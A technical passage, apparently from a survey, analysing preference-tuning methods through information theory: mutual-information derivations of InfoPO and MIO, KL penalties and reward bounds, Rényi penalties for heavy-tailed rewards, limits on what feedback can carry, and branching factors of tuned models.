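| InfoPO | 32.1 | 21.6 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

InfoPO is the only one of these methods that does well in every column. It leads DPO by about 10 points on GSM8K, partly because DPO made both models worse, while InfoPO improved them by 3 to 4 points. Before preference tuning, the models scored 28.1% and 46.3%, according to *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same baseline scores. Some of the other gains are small in absolute terms. On competition mathematics with Mistral, a relative improvement of 12% over the best baseline is a rise from 2.49% to 2.79%.

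Lv and colleagues tested MIO on Mistral-7B with eight benchmarks in mathematics, medicine and reasoning. MIO scored highest on five, by at most 0.14 percentage points. On GSM8K it scored 40.2%, compared with 36.5% for DPO and 41.8% for KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labeled good or bad.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. DPO on Mistral-7B scored 21.8% on GSM8K in one paper and 36.5% in the other, a difference larger than InfoPO's gain over DPO. Different ways of extracting the final answer could shift all the scores, but the rankings changed too. Direct imitation learning (DIL) beat DPO by 10 points in the imitation-learning paper, which introduced it, but lost to DPO by 8 points in Lv and colleagues' tests.

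### The same formulas without mutual information

MIO's formula is older than its derivation from MI. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, started from a guessing task: given a single response, decide whether it came from the ideal tuned policy or from the reference model. Their method, NCA, has this loss for preference pairs:

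−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l),

where r_w = β log u and r_l = β log v. At β = 1 this is the MIO loss, term for term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists NCA as an option in TRL, a widely used training library, and explains it as a remedy for falling likelihoods, with no mention of MI.

Lv and colleagues include NCA among their baselines. On GSM8K it scored 37.7%, and MIO scored 40.2%. Since the formulas match, the difference must come from β, other training settings or chance. β matters a great deal because the chosen response's probability stops rising at twice its reference value when β = 1, but at about a hundred times that value when β = 0.15, the largest β that Lv and colleagues tried for NCA.

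Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's advantage to the fact that it controls each response's absolute likelihood, while DPO controls only the difference in likelihood between two responses. They tested this on a dataset of reasoning problems. Averaged over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, a Mistral-7B model rose from 24.5% to 25.5% with DPO and to 35.7% with NCA. The larger Mixtral-8×7B started at 56.3%, fell to 50.1% with DPO and rose to 57.9% with NCA. The likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may still suit tasks such as summarization and role-playing, where the preferred response is only better than the other one, not a correct answer to reproduce.

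InfoPO also matches one of the three variants of DIL, a method that trains the policy to imitate chosen responses by estimating the ratio between their distribution and the reference model's. This variant, UKL, has the same loss as InfoPO up to a constant, but is derived without reference to MI. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) has since extended the density-ratio approach to agents.

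The two papers share a first author and report results for the same base models. On GSM8K, InfoPO scored 32.1% with Mistral and 49.1% with Llama, while the UKL variant scored 30.7% and 51.0%. These two versions of one loss differ by 1.4 and 1.9 points, so MIO's leads of 0.14 points or less look like noise.

Xiao and colleagues also compared UKL with DIL's other variants, which is close to the ablation that could separate the two explanations. A least-squares variant, which puts weight u on the chosen response and v² on the rejected one, also pushes down less on rejected responses as they become rare, but it estimates a chi-squared divergence, not MI. A third variant uses ordinary logistic classification. On GSM8K, all three scored between 30.7% and 33.1% with Mistral and between 49.0% and 51.0% with Llama. Across four benchmarks and two models, UKL came first in three of eight comparisons,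 the logistic variant in four and the least-squares variant in one. If MI were responsible for the gains, UKL should have clearly outperformed the others, because it is the variant that bounds MI.

### What the derivation predicts for InfoPO

The InfoPO derivation has a more basic problem. It assumes that rejected responses are samples from the reference model. Under that assumption, the average of the second term in the loss is

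Σ π_ref(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) = 1.

The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so this term is constant and contributes nothing to the expected gradient. The remaining term, −log π(y_w | x), is the loss for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses. Real data violate the assumption because rejected responses are worse than typical samples, and any advantage over fine-tuning must come from this difference.

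The earlier two-answer example shows the size of this effect. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and annotators prefer the better one in 73.1% of comparisons between the two. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses gives the better answer a probability of 73.1%, and so does InfoPO if the rejected responses are random samples from the reference model. If they are the responses that actually lost, InfoPO's optimum is about 85%. The extra 12 points come from contrasting chosen answers with bad ones, which the MI derivation leaves out.

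The benchmarks give a rough idea of where InfoPO's advantage comes from. In mathematics, CPO's plain likelihood term accounts for most of the gain over DPO. When Xiao and colleagues tuned an instruction-following Llama model on its own responses, GSM8K accuracy was 49.8% with DPO, 67.4% with CPO and 69.8% with InfoPO. CPO does poorly on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO is the closer competitor. But in the InfoPO runs, Xiao and colleagues also normalized likelihoods by response length, as SimPO does, which the MI bound doesn't call for. SimPO nearly matches InfoPO's win rate with Mistral, but InfoPO is still 6 points ahead with Llama.

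Lv and colleagues also justify their choice of bound by its gradients, saying that they want reliable gradients more than precise estimates. On synthetic data with a known MI, the Jensen–Shannon estimator was not consistently more accurate than the Donsker–Varadhan one, but its gradients varied less. Lower weights on rejected responses, combined with steady weights on chosen ones, therefore explain the results better than MI does. The missing control is a run that varies only these weights and keeps β and length normalization fixed.

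### An earlier dispute over the same question

Researchers who train image representations debated this question several years earlier. Many successful methods maximized a bound on the MI between two views of an image, and their developers credited MI for the success. Tschannen and colleagues tested this explanation with InfoNCE and NWJ, the bounds used to interpret DPO and InfoPO in terms of MI.

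One of their experiments on halved digit images varied the critic. A neural-network critic achieved the highest NWJ bound, but a linear classifier was barely more accurate on the learned representations than on raw pixels. A bilinear critic, which multiplies the two representations through a single matrix, achieved the lowest bound and the best accuracy.

Another experiment fixed the bound at 2 and then at 4 nats and varied the architecture. Convolutional networks clearly outperformed fully connected ones at both values, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained directly on digit labels. In a third test, the networks started out preserving their input almost perfectly, including added noise. Training on the bounds made them harder to invert even as classification improved. Discarding noise seems to have helped, but a method that maximized the true MI would have kept it.

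Tschannen and colleagues offered metric learning as an alternative explanation. With a simple inner-product critic, InfoNCE is equivalent to an established loss that places matching examples closer together than mismatched ones. This would explain why simple critics succeed and why it is important to choose good mismatched examples. In this explanation, as in the weighting explanation for InfoPO and MIO, the training signal matters more than the tightness of the bound.

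Some MI objectives are wrong for the task even when optimized exactly, so better estimators would not fix every case. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues studied agents that choose actions from a compressed representation of their surroundings in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021). They proved that maximizing the MI between the current representation and action, taken together, and the next representation preserves what an agent needs for any reward.

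Leaving out the action breaks this guarantee. In an example with four states, merging two of them does not reduce the MI between successive representations, but the agent needs to act differently in each, so it gets half the best possible reward. Maximizing the information that successive representations give about the action also fails, because the representation can discard things that the agent cannot control but must respond to, such as the color of a traffic light. Rakelly and colleagues showed that also requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward does not fix this objective.

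### A case where the information is the goal

Xie and colleagues apply MI to a problem it fits better. Their method, MI-EPO, trains one policy to follow adjustable priorities, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, which the user writes into the prompt. If the priorities don't affect the policy's responses, the MI between priorities and response is zero. Raising that MI is part of what users want. The policy determines how responses depend on priorities, so training can change the MI as well as the estimate of it.

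For each prompt, the method draws two sets of priorities at random and samples two responses under the first set. Reward models compare the responses on each objective, and a DPO loss combines the results according to the priorities. An additional InfoNCE loss compares each response's log-ratio under the first set with its log-ratio under the second. Because the second set is drawn independently, it provides proper negative samples, which rejected responses do not.

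Removing the additional loss turns MI-EPO into an existing method, MO-ODPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the MI term. Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume, which is larger when a policy achieves better trade-offs across a wider range of priorities. On a safety task with Alpaca-7B, hypervolume rose from 1.54 with MO-ODPO to 2.70 with MI-EPO, and the spread of rewards under fixed priorities fell by about half. With Qwen3-8B, hypervolume rose from 1.68 to 1.98 with two objectives and from 3.12 to 5.84 with three. Rewards under different priorities also overlapped less, as expected from the MI objective.

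This is better evidence for an MI objective than the InfoPO and MIO results, though it still relies on the rewards rather than a measurement of the MI. The update also departs from the bound, because Xie and colleagues block the gradient through the correct priorities, so the additional loss only makes a response less likely under the wrong ones. A penalty designed for that purpose might work equally well.

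## Is the KL penalty a limit on mutual information, and what does it bound?

The papers discussed so far describe preference tuning as raising mutual information (MI). *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) instead treats the KL penalty in the RLHF objective as a limit on the MI between prompt and response, and builds a general version of DPO from there. The argument starts from an exact identity, but that identity holds only under a condition that ordinary preference tuning violates.

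### When the penalty becomes mutual information

Suppose we measure the policy's departure from a distribution ζ(y) that is the same for every prompt. Tutunov and colleagues call ζ the prior. Let m(y) be the policy's marginal distribution, meaning how often it gives response y across all the prompts in the dataset. We can split the log-ratio in the penalty into two parts:

log(π(y | x) / ζ(y)) = log(π(y | x) / m(y)) + log(m(y) / ζ(y)).

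Now average over prompts and the policy's responses. The first part on the right becomes the MI between prompt and response, and the second becomes a KL divergence:

average KL(π(· | x) || ζ) = I(X; Y) + KL(m || ζ).

The last term is never negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the MI. It equals the MI when the prior matches the policy's own marginal. If we optimize the prior together with the policy, the RLHF problem therefore turns into

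maximize, over policies π: the average of r(x, y) − β · I(X; Y).

As Tutunov and colleagues point out, this is a problem from rate–distortion theory, which studies how few bits are needed to send a message when some error is tolerable. Here the prompt is the message, the policy is the channel, and lost reward is the error. Under the best policy, the response depends on the prompt only where this yields enough reward.

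For example, take two equally likely prompts, each with its own right answer. A right answer gets a reward of 1 on its own prompt and 0 on the other. A vague stock reply gets 0.8 on both. With β = 0.5, the best policy always gives the stock reply, which requires no information about the prompt. With β = 0.1, it gives the right answer 99.995% of the time and never gives the stock reply, and the MI is close to its maximum of 0.693 nats. The best policy switches between these two behaviors near β = 0.3.

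### Two policies with the same divergence

A mutual information penalty and an ordinary KL penalty can have very different values for the same policy. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and the base model responds to each with answer 1 half the time and answer 2 the other half. One tuned policy always gives answer 1, while another gives answer 1 to the first prompt and answer 2 to the second.

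| | Always answer 1 | A different answer for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence from the base model | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| MI between prompt and response | 0 | 0.693 nats |
| Divergence of the marginal from the base model | 0.693 nats | 0 |

The base model's responses don't depend on the prompt here, so the identity holds and the lower two rows add up to the top one. The KL penalty is the same for both policies. A mutual information penalty would be zero for the first policy, because its responses don't depend on the prompt either.

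This would be a serious weakness in practice. If a reward model overrates some stock phrase, a policy that answers every prompt with that phrase incurs no MI penalty, because the prior adapts to match the policy. The ordinary KL penalty discourages this kind of collapse.

### A prior for every variant of DPO

Tutunov and colleagues do not train with the MI penalty. They hold the prior fixed, repeat the derivation of DPO, and get a loss that they call mutual information DPO (MI-DPO):

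−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / ζ(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / ζ(y_l)) ).

They then choose priors that turn this loss into eight existing methods.

| Method | What the prior contains | Does it depend on the policy in training? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The reference model | No |
| DICE | The policy from the previous round of training | No |
| R-DPO | The reference model, with lower weight for longer responses | No |
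| Entropy-controlled DPO | The reference model times a power of the policy | Yes |
| SimPO | A power of the policy, adjusted by preference label | Yes |
| TDPO | The reference model, adjusted by its divergence from the policy at each token | Yes |
| TIS-DPO | The policy and reference model, with a weight for each token | Yes |
| SparsePO | The policy and reference model, with learned masks over tokens | Yes |

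All eight priors depend on the prompt, including DPO's, π_ref(y | x). The identity holds only if the prior does not depend on the prompt, so the mutual information interpretation applies to none of the eight methods. This is easy to miss because the paper writes ζ(y) on one side of an equation and π_ref(y | x) on the other.

An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes to the reference model's behavior, whether they raise or lower the mutual information (MI) between prompt and response. It does not limit the MI itself. Suppose the reference model already gives each of the two prompts its own answer. Before any tuning, the policy equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero, but the MI is already at its maximum.

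Five of the priors also contain the policy being trained. The derivation of the loss finds the best policy for a fixed prior, so it doesn't cover a prior that changes with every update. And if the prior may depend on the prompt and the policy, the framework can exactly reproduce any loss of the form −log σ(g(x, y_w) − g(x, y_l)), where g is an arbitrary score, by setting ζ to π(y | x) · exp(−g(x, y)/β). The list of priors is useful for comparing the methods' formulas, but it can't explain why one method works better than another.

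Tutunov and colleagues also propose optimizing the prior, and prove that this reaches a loss at least as low as any fixed prior does, which follows from having more quantities to adjust. But the loss can fall without any improvement in the policy. If no response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, we can bring the loss toward zero just by lowering the prior on chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The paper limits this by restricting the allowed priors, but the restriction doesn't make the prior that minimizes the preference loss equal to the policy's marginal. The penalty equals MI only when the prior is that marginal. The paper has no experiments testing whether a learned prior helps.

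### The information that the penalty does limit

A version of the identity does hold for ordinary tuning, with a different pair of variables. Fix the prompt, and imagine that we draw the preference dataset D at random, for instance by choosing which group of annotators to hire. Each dataset leads to a tuned policy π_D, but the reference model is the same for all of them. It can therefore play the role of the prior, and the same argument gives

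I(D; Y | X) ≤ average KL(π_D(· | x) || π_ref(· | x)).

The KL penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information between a response and the preferences behind the tuning. If two equally likely groups have opposite tastes, and each moves the policy from 50/50 to 73/27 toward the answer it prefers, the divergence and the mutual information are both 0.111 nats. If both groups prefer the same answer, the divergence is still 0.111 nats, but the mutual information is zero because the response gives no information about which group did the rating. This is because the KL penalty also penalizes changes that every dataset would produce.

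### What a given divergence can buy

KL divergence has more practical consequences when we relate it to reward. The simplest case involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, we draw n responses from the reference model and return the one with the highest score. This procedure is itself a policy, and its divergence from the reference model satisfies

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from replacing each response's reward with its percentile u among the reference model's responses. If there are no ties, percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of this density from the uniform one is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the highest-of-n distribution. The log n part is constant and the (n − 1) log u part averages −(n − 1)/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The rewards don't appear in this result, so the same n gives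 the same bound for any reward model.

Many papers used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2^n, so its divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16. The formula is accurate when each response is so unlikely that n samples rarely contain duplicates. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for most long answers but can be large for multiple-choice questions. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker conditions using the data processing inequality.

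Mroueh also bounds the reward that any policy can gain, whether it comes from sampling or training. The assumption is that rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. In that case

average reward under π − average reward under π_ref ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π || π_ref)).

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any positive λ, λ times the reward gain is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of exp(λ(r − mean)) under the reference model. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the log term to λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and minimizing over λ gives the bound.

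If rewards are exactly normally distributed, we can compare the bound with the actual gain from best-of-n. The table lists gains in standard deviations, assuming no ties.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on the gain | True expected gain | Win rate against one reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 94% |
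| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 99% |

Best-of-n comes within about 10% of the bound throughout, which helps to explain why such a simple method competes well with reinforcement learning. The ideal KL-penalized policy reaches the bound exactly, because reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that any policy that nearly matches the ideal reward within the same KL limit must also have a distribution over responses close to the ideal policy's. They show that best-of-n behaves this way for long responses if n is the exponential of the KL limit. Their proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum over tokens, which no real language model satisfies.

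We can estimate σ before tuning and use the reward bound to predict a ceiling for every method at a given divergence, which the training loss does not provide. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence, and Mroueh shows that no algorithm can avoid this while the assumption holds. Mroueh cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the reward model's score rose with the square root of the divergence, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

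The σ in the sub-Gaussian assumption can be larger than the reward's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds 1% of the time. The standard deviation is then 0.10. A policy that reproduces only the successful programs has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and gains 0.99. Using 0.10 for σ would give a ceiling of 0.30, which is below the true gain. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.33, which gives a ceiling just above the true gain. When successes are rare, the ceiling is therefore much higher than the one computed from the standard deviation.

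The bound also applies to the reward model's score, not directly to what people want. Mroueh considers a reward model that increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference model. The ceiling on true reward is then the square-root term minus a term proportional to a divergence, so it can rise at first and fall later. This matches the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed under heavy optimization, although Mroueh assumes the growing overestimate rather than deriving it.

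### When rare rewards are enormous

The square-root law fails if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are far more common than under a normal distribution. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, a result that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Kwa and colleagues.

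A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference model and still earn a much higher average reward. Suppose that a reward above t has probability exp(−√t) under the reference model, so the average reward is 2. A new policy copies the reference model, except that once in 10,000 times it samples from the reference model's responses with a reward above a million. These responses have a total probability of exp(−1000) under the reference model, so a policy that always sampled from them would have a KL divergence of 1,000 nats. Sampling from them once in 10,000 times keeps the KL divergence to at most 0.1 nats, but raises the average reward by about 100.

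To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(P || Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log( average under P of (P/Q)^(α−1) ).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the ordinary KL divergence. Larger values of α put more weight on responses whose probability has risen by an enormous factor. In the example above, the divergence of order 2 is about 980 nats, compared with 0.1 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the reward gain, for any reward whose tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. The bound on the gain grows like the divergence to the power 1/θ, so it rises faster when the tails are heavier. The bound is loose, since it allows a positive gain even at zero divergence.

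Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi limit of order 2 also changes the form of the best policy. With the KL penalty, the policy reweights each response by exp(r/β), and the average of this factor can be infinite for a heavy-tailed reward. With the Rényi limit, the weight grows only linearly with the reward above some threshold, and responses below the threshold get zero probability.

Best-of-n is safer than a KL penalty here because it can only return one of n responses sampled from the reference model. With 16 samples in the example, the expected best reward is about 13. In general, this expected reward grows like (log n)^(1/θ), so it is finite for any n. The policy with the million-point reward exists in theory, but finding the response it relies on would take around 10^434 samples from the reference model. A training algorithm can find that response faster if the reward model has a weakness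 that small changes to the policy can gradually exploit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it with a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. The scores of common reward models look roughly normal, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the order of the responses. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed as the training score kept climbing. The stronger model's score usually rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

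In another experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find strings of tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly even when the text was nonsense. A second reward model that was not used in training showed the same pattern. Its score eventually fell with a KL penalty and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

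These results support the theory, but the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. A KL run with a larger coefficient might also have avoided the collapse. Both experiments used a second reward model in place of human judgment.

### How much can preference labels carry?

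We can also count the information that goes into tuning. Each comparison has two possible verdicts, so its label carries at most one bit. The labels in a dataset of 60,000 comparisons therefore carry at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes.

Noise reduces the useful information in the comparisons. With the one-point reward gap from the earlier examples, each verdict carries only 0.16 bits (0.111 nats) about which response is better, or 1.2 kilobytes for 60,000 comparisons. Overlap between comparisons also reduces the total. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, but only 24 rankings are possible, so the six labels together carry at most 4.6 bits.

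The limit applies to the information that the labels add to the prompts and responses, and the texts themselves can contain much more. If the reference model gives each token of a 300-token response a probability of one half, the response contains 300 bits that the model could not predict, and 60,000 such responses contain more than 2 megabytes. A policy can learn facts, style or reasoning steps from these responses, especially if people or a stronger model wrote them. If the reference model wrote the responses itself, all the information about the annotators' tastes has to come from the labels.

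A small amount of information can still cause a large change in behavior. A single bit that selects between answering in English and in French would affect nearly every token the model produces. The 7.5 kilobytes limit how many outcomes the labels can select among, but they don't limit the KL divergence from the reference model.

### Does limited feedback put a floor under error?

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives lower and upper bounds on a tuned system's error from the limited information in feedback. In its model, a person has a target U, which is what they really want in a context S, forms a judgment H about it, and expresses that judgment as feedback Y. Each step can lose information. Cao defines the capacity C as the smaller of the most information that H can carry about U and the most that Y can carry about H, averaged over contexts. The data processing inequality then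 gives I(U; Y | S) ≤ C.

For the floor, suppose that there are M equally likely targets, each with its own suitable action. An action that suits one target has a loss of at least ε + Δ on any other. Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns missing information into a probability of error, then gives

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M).

With 1,024 targets, a loss of 1 for every mistake and one bit of feedback, the average loss is at least 0.8. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the error below this bound.

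That conclusion depends on the theorem's setup, in which every example has a new target and the system must act on one piece of feedback about it. In preference tuning, developers usually collect thousands of comparisons to learn tastes that annotators share. If the same target lies behind m comparisons, the feedback can carry up to m times as much information. With 1,024 possible targets, the floor then disappears at nine comparisons, and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the target with certainty.

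The ceiling comes from PAC–Bayes theory, which bounds a trained system's error on new data. Let Q be a distribution over model parameters that we fix before seeing the data, and P the distribution that training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ training loss + √( (KL(P || Q) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

To connect this with feedback, Cao uses the same identity that turned the KL penalty into MI. Here it applies to datasets and parameters in place of prompts and responses: the average of KL(P || Q) equals the MI between dataset and parameters, plus the divergence of the average P from Q. Cao then bounds the MI by

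m · C + m · I(U; S) + ρ,

where ρ is the information that the parameters hold about the dataset beyond what people wanted.

The first term grows with m, which cancels the m in the bound's denominator. If the capacity is one bit, that term alone adds √(0.693/2), or 0.59, to the bound on the average loss, no matter how much data we collect. Losses in this theory run from 0 to 1, so at a capacity of 2 nats the bound rules nothing out. The real KL(P || Q) may be much smaller, but then the useful guarantee comes from measuring it directly, not from the capacity of the feedback.

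The term ρ is another obstacle. Cao suggests controlling it with noise, early stopping or compression of the parameters to K possible values, the last of which gives ρ ≤ log K. For 7 billion parameters of 16 bits and 60,000 examples, the resulting bound on the added loss is about 800, although the loss can't exceed 1, so a useful bound would need far stronger compression.

The floor and the ceiling also apply to the same quantity only under two demanding conditions. The training data must come from the artificial set of M targets, and the training loss must equal the expected true loss given the feedback. Computing that loss requires knowing how feedback relates to what people want, which is what preference tuning is meant to discover. Cao leaves measuring human capacity to future work, so neither formula has a value for C.

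Cao suggests that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking appear once a model has learned the useful signal and starts to fit quirks of the feedback. This is plausible, but capacity is the wrong quantity to test it with. If annotators always chose the worse response, their choices would carry as much information as if they always chose the better one, because swapping the labels does not change mutual information. Likewise, a consistent bias toward flattery can mislead a model even when feedback is plentiful and precise.

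The floor is more relevant to personalization, where each new user brings a new target. Suppose a user has one of 1,024 equally likely tastes, and a system must identify the right one at least 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the system needs at least 8 bits about that user, and therefore at least eight yes-or-no comparisons. Data from other users can reduce this number only by showing in advance that some tastes are more likely than others.

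## What do entropy and divergence measured on a model's outputs show?

We can estimate the entropy and KL divergence of a model's outputs without the critic that mutual information usually requires. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so anyone who can run the model from before and after tuning can compute the exact probability each version assigns to a given text. We only have to estimate the average over texts, because there are too many possible responses to sum over.

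### From token probabilities to a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over positions t:

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σ log(π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens)).

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample responses from the policy and average this sum over them. The estimate is right on average, but the value from a single sample can be far off or even negative. In the earlier example, tuning raised the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, and the true divergence was 0.53 bits. A sampled "yes" gives an estimate of 0.85 bits, and a sampled "no" gives −2.32 bits.

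*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents a method that removes part of this noise. It computes the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly at each position and samples only the text before it. In the one-word example, this gives 0.53 bits every time. Estimates for longer responses still have some sampling error, because the divergence at each position depends on the sampled text before it, but they can never be negative. The method takes little extra computation, since the model already computes the full distribution to generate each token.

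One paper tested several estimators on a GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. The model's average divergence from the reference model over 512 prompts was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for the paper's own method. The typical error for a single prompt would be about 23 times as large, because averaging 512 independent estimates divides the standard deviation by √512. A popular alternative, which adds a correction that keeps every estimate from going negative, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its correction contains the ratio π_ref/π, a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the tuned model, which is very large for responses that tuning has made very rare.

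We can estimate entropy in the same way, by averaging the entropy of the next-token distribution along sampled responses. Tuning can change a distribution without changing its entropy, but KL divergence detects the change. If the reference model gives two answers with probabilities 90% and 10% and tuning swaps them, the entropy stays at 0.33 nats, but the KL divergence is 1.76 nats.

### The branching factor

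Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, turn entropy into a count that is easier to picture. For responses of N tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp( H(Y | x) / N ),

the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. A model that always chooses evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4, and one that always chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has a branching factor of 1.38. Small differences compound. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to about a million equally likely responses, and a branching factor of 1.2 to only 38. (The effective rank of representations also converts an entropy into a count, but it describes activations, not outputs.)

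Yang and colleagues compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their tuned versions, sampling 50 responses per prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and prompts made of random characters. The tuned models' branching factors were two to five times lower overall, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of a response (1.2 instead of 12). Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

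A low branching factor helps explain why sampling settings matter less after tuning. On science and mathematics questions, more random sampling lowered the base Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered the tuned version's only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the base version fell from 54.0% to 37.0% and the tuned version from 63.0% to 50.5%.

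The absolute numbers depend on how Yang and colleagues sampled. They kept only the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability, and computed entropy after this cut. If a model gives one token a probability of 91%, the cut removes every other token, and the branching factor at that step is 1. Without the cut it would be at least 1.35. The ratio between base and tuned models could therefore differ for the full distributions. The estimates also rose as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64, so they treat the absolute values as lower bounds and trust the ratios more.

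The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, even in base models. To find out whether tuning causes this, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. Models seem to narrow their choices as they condition on their own text, while tuning lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

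### How much of the drop comes from preference tuning?

The tuned Llama models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning, so the factor of two to five includes the effects of both. To separate the stages, Yang and colleagues measured intermediate versions of other models on story writing. For OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter version, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

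In a third set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. On a logarithmic scale, where successive reductions add up, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 87% of the total reduction. Preference tuning's share of the reduction thus varies widely between training recipes.

Iterative DPO, which collects new preferences on the current policy's responses, preserved more variety than ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh responses expose the policy to possibilities missing from a fixed dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also trains on the current policy's responses, yet it narrowed the distribution as much as DPO did.

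Yang and colleagues propose that tuning narrows the choices by using stylistic words such as "Sure" to steer the model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. They tested this with a method from *Nudging* (2024), in which a small tuned model supplies a word whenever a large base model gives no next word a high probability. A 70-billion-parameter base Llama model wrote most of each response, and an 8-billion-parameter tuned one supplied occasional words, mostly near the beginning. The branching factor dropped as the response went on.

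This supports the idea that a few words can move a base model into a narrow range of continuations. However, the small model takes over where the base model has the most options, so some of the drop might occur whichever words were inserted. Inserting other plausible words at the same positions would show how much of the drop depends on the small model's particular words.

### Where along a response does the change lie?

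The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the KL divergence between a tuned model and its base model over whole responses is a sum of expected divergences, one per position. This lets us see where in a response the tuned model departs from the base model.

An early study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), used ranks instead of divergences. At each position, it looked up the rank of the tuned model's most likely token in the base model's distribution. It called a position "shifted" if that token ranked below third, and found that few positions shifted. *Nudging* found that the base and tuned models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. The base model gave its top token a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions affected by tuning.

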